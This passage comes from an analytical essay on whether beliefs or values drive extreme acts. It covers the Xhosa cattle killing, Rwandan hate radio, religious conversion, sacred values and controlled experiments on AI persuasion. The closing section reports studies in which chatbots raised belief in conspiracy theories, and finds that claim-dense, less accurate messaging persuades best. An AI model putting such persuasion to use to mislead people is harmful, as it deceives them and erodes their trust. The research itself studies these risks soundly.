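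Other critics emphasise the colony's role more. Bradford and Qotole's *A great debate* describes how Grey's officials took most of Xhosaland on the "spurious grounds" that the believers wanted war, and how hunger then scattered the population. On that account, the prophecy can explain why people had no food, but not everything that followed. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) also emphasises frontier wars and the loss of land, with lungsickness as the trigger.

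Historians also disagree about where the prophecy came from. Peires identified Nongqawuse's uncle Mhlakaza, who promoted her message, as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert and former servant of an Anglican archdeacon. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls this a "delusion". If she is right, Peires loses some of his evidence for Christian influence, but he still has missionaries' reports of how eagerly the Xhosa took up the idea of resurrection. Accounts of the movement also depend heavily on Peires, who as of 2022 had written the only book-length narrative of it (University of Cape Town, *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*, 2022). His main source for the vision dates from 1888, and colonial officials and missionaries wrote much of his other source material.

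These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Defeat, hunger for land and dying cattle help to explain why so many people believed Nongqawuse, and the belief explains why they destroyed their food. Without the prophecy, it is hard to see why people short of cattle would also burn their corn. But this case can't show whether correcting the belief would have changed what people did, because by the time the prophecy had failed for good, most men had no cattle left to spare.

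### Heaven and hell

Nongqawuse promised a better life on earth, and soon, so her followers could see that it had not arrived. People who believe in heaven have no date to wait for, and many think the reward never ends. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal saw that if B is infinite, p × B is also infinite for any p above zero. No finite C can outweigh it, whether C is an hour in church or everything a person has.

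The same argument works if heaven is finite but lasts long enough. Suppose a man counts all he could lose on earth, including his life, as 1,000, and each year in heaven as 1. He thinks a certain act has a 1% chance of getting him there. If he believes heaven lasts a thousand years, the act is worth 10 to him and he declines. If he believes it lasts a million years, the act is worth 10,000 and he agrees. His values are the same in both cases, so the different decision comes entirely from his belief about how long heaven lasts. For any earthly loss C and any chance p, the act is worthwhile to him if heaven lasts longer than C/p years. Even if p were one in a million, a little over a billion years would be enough.

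Most people who believe in heaven live much as their neighbours do, perhaps partly because they care less about the distant future. If the first year of heaven is worth 1 unit to a believer and each later year counts 1% less than the one before, an endless heaven is worth only 100 units to him in total, so he will not give up 1,000 units for it. Believers may also be only half convinced, or their belief may rarely affect what they do.

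The promise of heaven motivates an extreme act only if people believe the reward depends on that act. A man who expects to reach heaven through ordinary decency gains nothing by martyrdom, and if he thinks God punishes killers, his hope of heaven is a reason not to kill. If the reward is truly infinite, comparing expected values can even fail to guide the choice. When prayer and holy war each have some chance of leading to heaven, both have infinite expected value, so the comparison can't show which is better. A preacher who wants extreme conduct therefore has to persuade people that heaven depends on a particular act. This is still a change of belief, but a much more specific one than coming to believe in heaven.

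Comparisons between countries suggest that beliefs about the afterlife might affect everyday conduct. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (Shariff and Rhemtulla, 2012) used surveys from 67 countries and found that crime was lower where more people believed in hell and higher where more people believed in heaven, even after adjusting for national income and inequality. This may be because fear of punishment deters people from crime, while hope of forgiveness makes them more willing to commit it. *Religion and Economic Growth across Countries* (Barro and McCleary, 2003) found that economies grew faster where belief in heaven and hell was strong relative to church attendance, and suggests that such beliefs encourage traits that make people more productive.

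Neither result is strong evidence about individuals. A country could have many believers in heaven and a lot of crime without the believers committing it. Countries also differ in their history, their police and how they record crime, and no study can control for every difference. Most people who believe in hell also believe in heaven, so separating the two effects depends on countries where many people believe in heaven but not hell.

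Barro and McCleary tried to separate cause from effect by using facts such as whether a country has a state religion. This works only if those facts affect growth through religion alone, which is doubtful. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan (2012) re-examined the growth data in *Is God in the Details?* and found that little of the result survived under other reasonable ways of setting up the analysis. Neither study measured people's values, which could explain both a country's beliefs and its behaviour. The case that belief in heaven can drive people to extremes still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

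### Hate radio in Rwanda

Fear can have the same effect as hope, even when the threat is finite. In April 1994, Hutu extremists seized power in Rwanda after the president's assassination. By late July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, the country's main minority, along with many moderate Hutu. Throughout these months, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station with close ties to the new government, called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

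Much of RTLM's broadcasting consisted of factual claims. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) summarises a content analysis in which the most common inflammatory statements were reports of atrocities by the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), allegations that Tutsi in the region were part of the war or of a conspiracy, and allegations that the RPF wanted power over the Hutu. The RPF was a real rebel army, led by Tutsi refugees, that had invaded Rwanda in 1990. RTLM added the claims that Tutsi civilians were part of the same enemy and that the Hutu had to kill or be killed.

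To someone who believed this, killing could look like self-defence. Suppose that a man counts killing an innocent neighbour as a loss of 100 and the death of his own children as a loss of 1,000. By the rule, he will kill once he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it will save his children. If he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance of a plot, he does not have to be convinced of it, only persuaded that the chance is slightly above 10%. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts that the radio mattered much but similarly argues that complying with even the most extreme appeal may seem rational during a war, because wrongly ignoring a real threat could do so much harm.

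But false beliefs are only part of the explanation. RTLM also told its listeners, truthfully, that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property. It threatened Hutu who refused to take part, and the threat was real, since soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutu opponents. A man who killed because he feared for his own life had been coerced more than deceived. Others killed for gain. Some of the perpetrators Yanagizawa-Drott quotes talk mostly about the sheet metal and cows they took home. Wanting more cows is ordinary, but someone who will kill his neighbours to get them already places very little value on their lives, and false beliefs aren't needed to explain what he does.

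Yanagizawa-Drott tried to measure how much of the killing the broadcasts caused. He relied on Rwanda's hills, because two villages in the same district, at similar heights and distances from a transmitter, can have very different reception if a hill happens to block the signal to one. Comparing areas with and without a signal would not be enough, since RTLM might have put its two transmitters where people were already more hostile to the Tutsi. He calculated reception for 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

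Villages with full reception of the station had 62–69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Few villages had close to full reception, though, and a one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with 12–13% more people prosecuted. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to the station, or roughly 10% of the total. The share was about 29% for organised militia violence, and most of that came from villages near those with reception rather than from the villages with reception themselves. Reception of the government's Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme, had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone does not seem to explain the result.

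Straus's *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) had already challenged the popular view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, and most said that local people had recruited them. The most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Straus accepts that the radio had some influence in certain conditions, particularly on hardliners. The 2019 update of the paper concludes that the broadcasts set off certain attacks, especially around the capital.

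These accounts are more compatible than they look. If the radio accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, most had other reasons for taking part. Its effect on neighbouring villages also fits Straus's account, in which a violent core went out to recruit others.

Danning objects that reception is not the same as listening. About 34% of households owned a radio, but in Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20% of the population had reception, which suggests that people listened in places missing from the reception map. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at work and at their neighbours' houses, and many farmed on hillsides where the signal was better than at home. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

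This criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't clearly imply a smaller effect. If people in villages without a signal heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate the station's effect. The criticism is more damaging if reception was correlated with something else that made violence more likely, such as where the government had resettled people on the slopes.

Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages that were not used to fit the statistical model. Given two such villages, the model identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4% of the time when it included reception and 64.5% when it did not. Reception was therefore nearly useless for these predictions. It could still have had a real average effect, because a 12% difference would add little to the predictions when villages differ by much more than that. Danning, who wrote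 the article while at the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech organisation, says his results do not mean the broadcasts had no effect. Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% seems a plausible but uncertain estimate.

Even if we knew exactly how much violence the radio caused, we would not know how much false beliefs caused. A recruiter at the door could also spread the story about a Tutsi plot, and many perpetrators who had not listened to RTLM told one researcher that they had heard its messages from others. The radio's effect also may not have come entirely from beliefs. RTLM called the Tutsi cockroaches, which may have made listeners care less about them or want to hurt them. Yanagizawa-Drott describes both possibilities but cannot separate them because he measured prosecutions, not what people thought or wanted, so his result counts as mixed under the working rule.

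Research on Nazi radio, which Danning cites, suggests that the effect of propaganda also depended on what listeners already believed or felt. Anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but to fewer in places where anti-Semitism had been low. This is some evidence against the idea that false beliefs are enough to turn people with ordinary values into persecutors. It doesn't refute that idea, because people in the more hostile places may have already held false beliefs about Jews as well as hating them.

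Another of Yanagizawa-Drott's findings fits the belief channel better. RTLM had about half as much effect on total violence where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, and the pattern for literacy was similar. He suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers that did not follow the government's line. If so, other sources of information partly corrected what RTLM broadcast. But people with more schooling may also have had different values, and no one surveyed them about this.

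## How religions and ideologies change what people care about

Most of the convicted killers Straus interviewed in Rwanda said local people had recruited them. Religious converts also often join through someone they know. Some sociologists and psychologists therefore think people tend to make friends in a group and share its rituals first, then come to care about the group and its causes for their own sake, and take up the doctrine last. If so, disproving the doctrine may change little, because the new loyalties will remain.

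### Friendship before doctrine

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied a small religious group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised the group's name, but it was the early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. They observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, their families and people who had shown interest but not joined. The group then had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them.

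In "Becoming a World-Saver" (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark concluded that a fully committed convert had met seven conditions. She had felt acute tension for a long time, tended to see her problems in religious terms, and was already looking for a new faith. She met the group at a turning point in her life, became close to at least one member, had no outside ties strong enough to hold her back, and then spent time with members every day.

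The friendships usually came before the belief. Miss Lee, who brought the doctrine from Korea, recalled being happy among its followers while she still "could not agree with the message intellectually". Her first American convert was a housewife, and the next four were two of the housewife's neighbours, one neighbour's husband and the husband's workmate. All five accepted the doctrine, but they gave the group their time and money only many months later, after Miss Lee moved in among them. A newly married student left the group in tears because his wife could not accept it. He still thought its message was probably true, and stopped believing only months later.

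Beliefs also mattered. Every convert already thought that spirits intervene in the world and that each person is on earth for a purpose. Members also told newcomers that early converts would hold the best positions in God's kingdom, or, as one put it, be "in on the ground floor of something big". Someone with ordinary ambitions who believed this might join because of it.

Joining through a friend doesn't show that a person's values have changed either. Lofland and Stark describe the final step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends", which sounds like a change of belief. Three women might join through the same friend. Ann trusts his judgement and now believes the doctrine, Beth enjoys his company, and Cora has come to care about the group itself. They attend the same meetings, but two events would show how they differ.

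| | The friend moves away | She stops believing the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | stays | leaves |
| Beth | leaves | stays |
| Cora | stays | stays |

Only Cora has the kind of new loyalty that the friendship-first account requires. Lofland and Stark had no systematic way to distinguish her from Ann or Beth, so their study counts as mixed under the working rule.

Later researchers confirmed the role of friendship but doubted most of the other conditions. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, studied American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and they sampled 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper. In 82% of these, the member had joined through someone they already knew. Members did not have to give up friends outside the movement, and were told to cultivate them as possible converts.

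The converts remembered tension before they joined, with about three personal problems each. But Snow and Phillips point out that other Americans had problems too. In a 1957 survey, 75% of adults reported trouble raising their children and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown. Converts also tend to retell their past to fit their new faith, so the conversion may partly explain why they remember their youth as unhappy.

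The 82% figure also needs a comparison. Most people who know a believer never convert, and testimonies in a newspaper the movement used for recruiting leave out the friends who refused. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies, including these two. Close ties with members seemed important in eight. Greil and Rudy also say that intensive contact mattered in all ten, although they list no evidence of it for the Mormons. They mention one study with a more useful comparison, in which people who joined the Unification Church after a workshop had fewer outside ties than those who attended but did not join.

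Greil and Rudy also criticise researchers for treating everyone who joins a group as a convert. Some Hare Krishna members may have committed themselves long before they understood or accepted the movement's ideas, and active members of a UFO group kept doubting its teachings. These cases support the view that people can take part before they believe. But some members may have changed how they spent their time without changing their beliefs or values.

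### Sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. If a person only weighs gains against losses, a larger payment should make any compromise at least slightly easier to accept. Some psychologists called such values "pseudosacred" because people in earlier laboratory experiments seemed to give them up when offered enough. Those experiments mostly used North American students and unrealistic scenarios.

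*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with people who had much more at stake. The study surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Each person considered hypothetical peace deals that required a major concession, such as settlers giving up most of the West Bank or refugees giving up the right to return to homes in Israel.

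The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw the basic deal. The second saw the same deal with an added material benefit, such as $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years, or a life free of violence. The third saw the basic deal with a symbolic concession by the other side, such as an Israeli declaration giving up what Israel believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

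All the participants opposed compromise, but only some ruled it out no matter how much it would benefit their people. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of settlers, 54% of students and about four in five refugees. Adding a benefit to the compromise increased their anger and their support for violent opposition. It reduced both among the other participants, as would be expected if they were simply weighing gains against losses.

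Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Compared with the basic deal, they roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by about three quarters. Yet the concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, which is one of the obvious changes in belief that might have explained these effects.

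The rule p × B > C can account for an offer that backfires if being paid is itself a loss. Suppose each extra million dollars is worth 1 to a settler, but he counts taking it for the land as a betrayal worth −2. Each extra million then makes the deal worse for him. Beliefs could also explain some of his anger, because he might take the money as evidence that the other side thinks his people are for sale. An apology might likewise persuade him that the other side respects him.

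Ginges and colleagues recorded what people felt and said about imaginary deals, not what they would do if offered a real one. They also did not follow anyone over time. Their experiments show that some people already have values they won't trade for money, but not how people acquire those values or whether anyone could instill them on purpose.

### Whether a sacred value rests on a belief about God

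A person can refuse every offer of money without having unusual final values. A settler who wants only to be happy should refuse any finite sum for the land if he thinks that giving it up would make him lose an eternity in heaven, as in Pascal's argument. His refusal would depend on a belief about what God commands and how God punishes disobedience.

Suppose a rabbi the settler trusts convinces him that God permits the withdrawal. If the settler had only feared punishment, he would now be willing to bargain. He would also bargain if he cared about obeying God for its own sake, because his belief about what obedience requires would have changed, but his final value would not. If he had come to love the land itself, he would still refuse. A survey that had asked him beforehand only whether he would trade the land for peace would have recorded the same answer in all three cases.

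Surveys rarely ask a devout person who refuses a trade whether he would still refuse if he stopped believing that God had forbidden it. The question is hard to ask because he may reject the premise or find it offensive. Without an answer, nobody can tell how much a change of belief would weaken his refusal.

Some evidence suggests that values can become sacred without a religious belief. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran as finding the same backfire effect over Iran's right to nuclear capability and the Palestinian right of return, neither of which began as a religious issue. Fear of hell is therefore unlikely to have made these values sacred. They might still depend on other beliefs, such as the belief that a nation that gives in once will have to give in again.

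Fear of punishment also doesn't explain well why larger offers make people angrier. It explains why they refuse any sum, but someone who refuses out of fear has no obvious reason to be more insulted by a larger offer. The anger seems easier to explain if people care about the land, or about not being someone who sells it.

### Attendance, prayer and identity fusion

*Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks* (Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan, 2009) compares, in four studies, two explanations for why religion might lead people to support suicide attacks. If beliefs about God are the reason, support might be higher among those who pray most, but if loyalty to the group matters more, it should be higher among those who worship together most often. In two surveys of Palestinians, people who attended religious services more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but how often they prayed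 was unrelated to their support. An experiment that reminded Israeli settlers of either prayer or synagogue attendance gave a similar result. In a survey of six religions in six countries, regular attendance predicted a combination of willingness to die for one's God and hostility towards outsiders, but regular prayer did not.

Because the pattern repeats across countries and faiths, it is less likely to be specific to one conflict. But Liddle, Machluf and Shackelford, in *Understanding suicide terrorism*, call the test of religious belief conceptually flawed, and there is a good reason to think so. Frequency of prayer measures devotion, not beliefs about what God rewards. Two men might both pray five times a day while one believes that suicide attackers go to heaven and the other that they go to hell. If both beliefs are common, frequency of prayer could be unrelated to support for attacks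 even if beliefs about heaven strongly affected that support.

Attendance does not measure loyalty alone either, because people who go to a mosque or synagogue meet friends there but also hear sermons, and may learn from other worshippers whom to fear. The surveys would have needed questions about particular beliefs, such as what happens to a martyr, to separate these influences. They are evidence against the idea that piety in general makes people violent, but they do not rule out that a specific belief does.

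The psychologist William Swann and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse have studied a stronger form of attachment called identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. A common measure shows people pictures of two circles, one for themselves and one for the group, that overlap to different degrees. Those who choose the picture with their own circle entirely inside the group's count as fused. In experiments by Swann and colleagues, Spaniards who were fused with their country were more likely than those who weren't to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save other Spaniards.

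Whitehouse, Swann and colleagues also surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war. The fighters reported very strong fusion with their battalions, and those on the front line felt as close to their battalions as to their families. Whitehouse argues that frightening or painful experiences, including some initiation rituals, can bind people together in this way. The survey can't establish that combat had this effect, because men who were already fused may have been more willing to go to the front.

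Fusion with a group looks more like a value than anything else in this literature does, because a fused person seems to care about the group as he cares about himself or his family. But researchers often measure fusion by using a questionnaire to ask people whether the group makes them strong, which is partly a question about belief. A man who overestimates his battalion's strength, for example, may take risks because he expects to survive them.

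### A lottery for the pilgrimage to Mecca

None of the studies so far assigned people at random to join a group or take part in its rituals. Pakistan did something close to this when it allocated visas by lottery for the January 2006 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) compared winners with losers. Of 134,948 applicants, 59% won, and the two groups were similar in age, sex, education and the other details on their application forms.

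The researchers interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants from the Punjab, five to eight months after the pilgrimage. Almost all the winners (99%) had gone, but so had 11% of the losers, by other routes. Winning therefore raised a person's chance of going by 88 percentage points. The estimated effect of the pilgrimage itself is essentially the difference between winners and losers divided by 0.88. For example, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations on some measure would give an estimated effect of about 0.16.

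The Hajj had a fairly small effect on prayer, fasting and other practices common to Muslims everywhere, enough to move an average person ahead of about 56% of those who stayed at home. Pilgrims were also less attached to South Asian customs such as wearing amulets. They became more tolerant, although critics of the Hajj had feared that it would turn Muslims against outsiders. The share who called Osama bin Laden's goals incorrect rose from 6.8% to 13.1%. Pilgrims were also 17% more likely to say that it is never right to physically punish someone who has dishonoured the family.

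Clingingsmith and colleagues conclude that mixing with Muslims from around the world probably did most to cause these changes, though they can't rule out a spiritual change. Doctrine does not seem to have been the cause, because pilgrims gained no formal religious knowledge. They did learn how differently other Muslims live and worship. Those who travelled in small parties, and so had more chance to meet foreigners, learned more about this and came to think better of other nationalities.

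Mixing with Muslims from other countries can still change people through their beliefs. They suggest that a Pakistani woman who sees a pious Indonesian woman treat her husband as an equal may decide that she is allowed to do so too. She would have learned something about what Islam permits, and might have wanted more equality all along.

One result, however, suggests that the pilgrims may have come to care more about equality in general. Their largest shift towards seeing groups as equal was in their views of people of other religions. Only Muslims may go to Mecca, so contact with these people there can't have caused the shift. This reasoning resembles the carry-over test and has the same weakness, because a broad new belief that strangers are usually decent would also carry over to people the pilgrims hadn't met.

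### Protestant classes in the Philippines

The Hajj involves weeks of shared ritual and little teaching. An experiment in the Philippines, reported in *Randomizing religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2020), was closer to the reverse. The researchers worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical anti-poverty organisation, which offered very poor families a course in Protestant theology and values, taught in 15 weekly half-hour sessions. They assigned the invitations at random, and in a 2018 version of the paper they analysed results for 6,276 households.

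Six months after the course ended, the invited households were more religious and had higher incomes. They did not work significantly more, consume more or feel more satisfied with life, and they rated their own economic standing lower than the other households rated theirs. The researchers suggest that the course may have raised incomes by increasing "grit", or perseverance, but they call this analysis exploratory. After thirty months, people in the invited group were no longer more religious, but they were still more likely to be Protestant and less likely to be Catholic.

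The table sorts the main outcomes of both experiments. The numbers are effects in standard deviations.

| | Hajj | Philippine course |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Knowledge of differences within Islam (+0.15); knowledge of the wider world (+0.08) | Own economic rank (lower at six months) |
| Values | Judging different sects, ethnic groups and religions equal (+0.13) | Perhaps grit, if perseverance is something people care about and not only a habit |
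| Behaviour | Reported prayer and fasting (+0.16); reported local practices (−0.10) | Income (higher at six months); labour supply (no clear change) |
| Cannot be sorted | Views of other nationalities (+0.15); views of women's abilities and standing (+0.12) | Religiosity; becoming Protestant |

Even the entries under "Values" do not count as changes of value under the working rule, because people's beliefs changed at the same time and may explain them, so both experiments are mixed. The Philippine course is especially hard to classify because it taught theology and values together. A family might earn more because it was told that God rewards honest work or because it was taught to admire honest work. Becoming Protestant could mean accepting a doctrine, feeling loyal to a congregation, or just giving an interviewer a different answer.

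These two studies have an advantage over the others because random assignment shows that religious experience and teaching can change people, not just attract those who are already different. They don't show whether beliefs or values changed first. To find that out, researchers using a lottery would also have to measure beliefs and values separately, and several times.

### What is left for belief

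Conversion studies suggest that people often join a movement through friends, and that persuading strangers of its doctrine is not the main way it gains committed followers. People who accept a doctrine but spend little time among believers may do little about it. But close bonds do not determine what a group will do. Attendance at worship predicts hostility to outsiders in some surveys, while the Hajj, where two million people worship together, made Pakistani pilgrims more tolerant. Bonding alone cannot explain this difference, and a likely explanation is what people hear and see in the group. Xhosa loyalty to a chief might have supported almost any project, but it took a prophecy to convince people that they should kill their cattle.

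Belief may therefore influence what members do more than whether they join. It could also matter for joining, since the converts Lofland and Stark studied already believed in active spirits, and people can come to believe what a friend says because they trust him. Whether religion works mainly through belief remains unsettled, because the studies that found strong loyalties did not test whether those loyalties would survive the loss of the beliefs.

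The Unification Church survived after the Garden of Eden failed to return by 1967, and sociologists were still studying its recruits around 1980. Some early members may have stayed because they had come to care about each other. Others may have accepted a new explanation or a later date, and newer recruits may never have heard of the 1967 date. A researcher could have learned a good deal about which members were like Ann and which were like Cora by asking them in 1966 what they would do if nothing happened, then finding them again in 1968.

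## Experiments in which AI changes beliefs

In experiments with chatbots, researchers can measure a belief, randomly assign people to different conversations and measure the belief again a few minutes later. Researchers who study conversion, by contrast, usually meet people after they have joined a movement, too late to record what they believed before. The clearest results from the chatbot experiments concern conspiracy theories, because these make factual claims, such as that NASA faked the moon landings.

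### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4, which was instructed to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that belief fell by 20%, that the reduction persisted two months later, and that earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had been far less successful. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to theories that are still taking shape.

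*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a similar experiment. Fact-based conversations durably reduced belief in the theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. Hostility to a group may therefore rest partly on false beliefs about it, as it may have among RTLM's listeners in Rwanda.

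In all this work, the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether it could persuade people equally well when arguing for one. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot meant to argue either for or against the theory. Because people started near the middle of the scale, their belief had room to rise or fall.

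The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for the models that mostly did as they were told.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, arguing for the truth did not consistently change beliefs more than arguing against it, but it was more likely to produce very large changes. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, belief changed by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it usually refused to promote a theory and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

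People seem to have had little sense that anything was wrong. Those who heard arguments for the theory rated them as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. The chatbot also didn't always need many false claims to persuade people. Belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. A selection of true but suggestive facts can support a false conclusion, and a fact-checker who checks each claim separately may then find little to correct.

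Everyone who heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which a chatbot explained that the first conversation had misled them and rebutted its false claims. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails) to control behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the second lowered it to 10%. On average, the correction reduced belief by 19.2 points in the experiment with the unsafeguarded model, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation, and by 15.4 points with standard GPT-4o, to 3.2 points below that level.

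Under the working rule, these are changes of belief, and they were followed by something close to a correction test, although the correction pushed belief in the theory below its starting level. The correction was itself a persuasive conversation, and people had just learned that someone had lied to them in support of the theory. It also came immediately, from the same kind of source that had persuaded them. Outside an experiment, a correction might come months later from someone they distrust, or never. Since the researchers could not ethically leave people deceived, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

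In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. The case for the theory had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in support by just under 9 points, and Gemini raised it by about 4. None of these increases was statistically significant.

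Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. In the rule p × B > C, this risk is part of C for posting but not for believing. Someone whose confidence has risen from 50% to 70% may still not be sure enough to risk looking foolish, in which case her belief has changed but she has not yet acted on it.

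These participants were unsure to begin with, but *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments on people who already held views about housing, immigration and economic policy. A chatbot tried either to strengthen or to weaken each person's view. The chatbot reduced people's confidence but did not increase it, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. For people who already hold a view, AI may therefore be better at creating doubt than at strengthening conviction, at least in short conversations.

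### Political opinions

Experiments on politics are harder to classify, because they mostly measure attitudes. The largest, reported by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Simon (2026) summarises the main results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Attitudes moved by about 10 points out of 100 on average, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained one month later. A conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. Training a model to persuade helped more than making it larger, and the most effective instruction to a model was to pack the conversation with facts. Tailoring the argument to the person had little effect. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

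Other studies broadly agree that AI can change political opinions. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. About a third of that shift remained some weeks later. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

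In Argyle (2025), AI messages changed attitudes, but neither tailoring them nor letting people interact with the AI made them much more persuasive than one generic message. The tailoring result matches the *Levers* experiments, but the conversation result conflicts with them. On conversation, *Levers* deserves more weight because its experiments were much larger.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each person rated a British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

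Some of the human persuaders had won a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research. They later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000.

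| Persuader | Change in attitude compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 13.9 |

After talking to the AI, 48% of the people who had opposed the policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

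Most of this change had faded by September 2026, when the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants, usually about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who had only been trying to please the researchers would probably not have kept any of the change for so long.

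### How far quantity of information explains the advantage

In the table, the AI loses its whole advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limit it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

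Two other results suggest that much of the persuasion came from these claims. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accuracy seemed to matter little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people were nearly as likely to suspect an honest persuader of lying as a dishonest one.

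The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive the debaters and the AI were. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made only about five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Perhaps they chose their claims better, or won people over in some other way. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade by giving information, so it is not surprising that it differed from the debaters in how much information it gave. A model instructed to tell moving stories might persuade people for a different reason.

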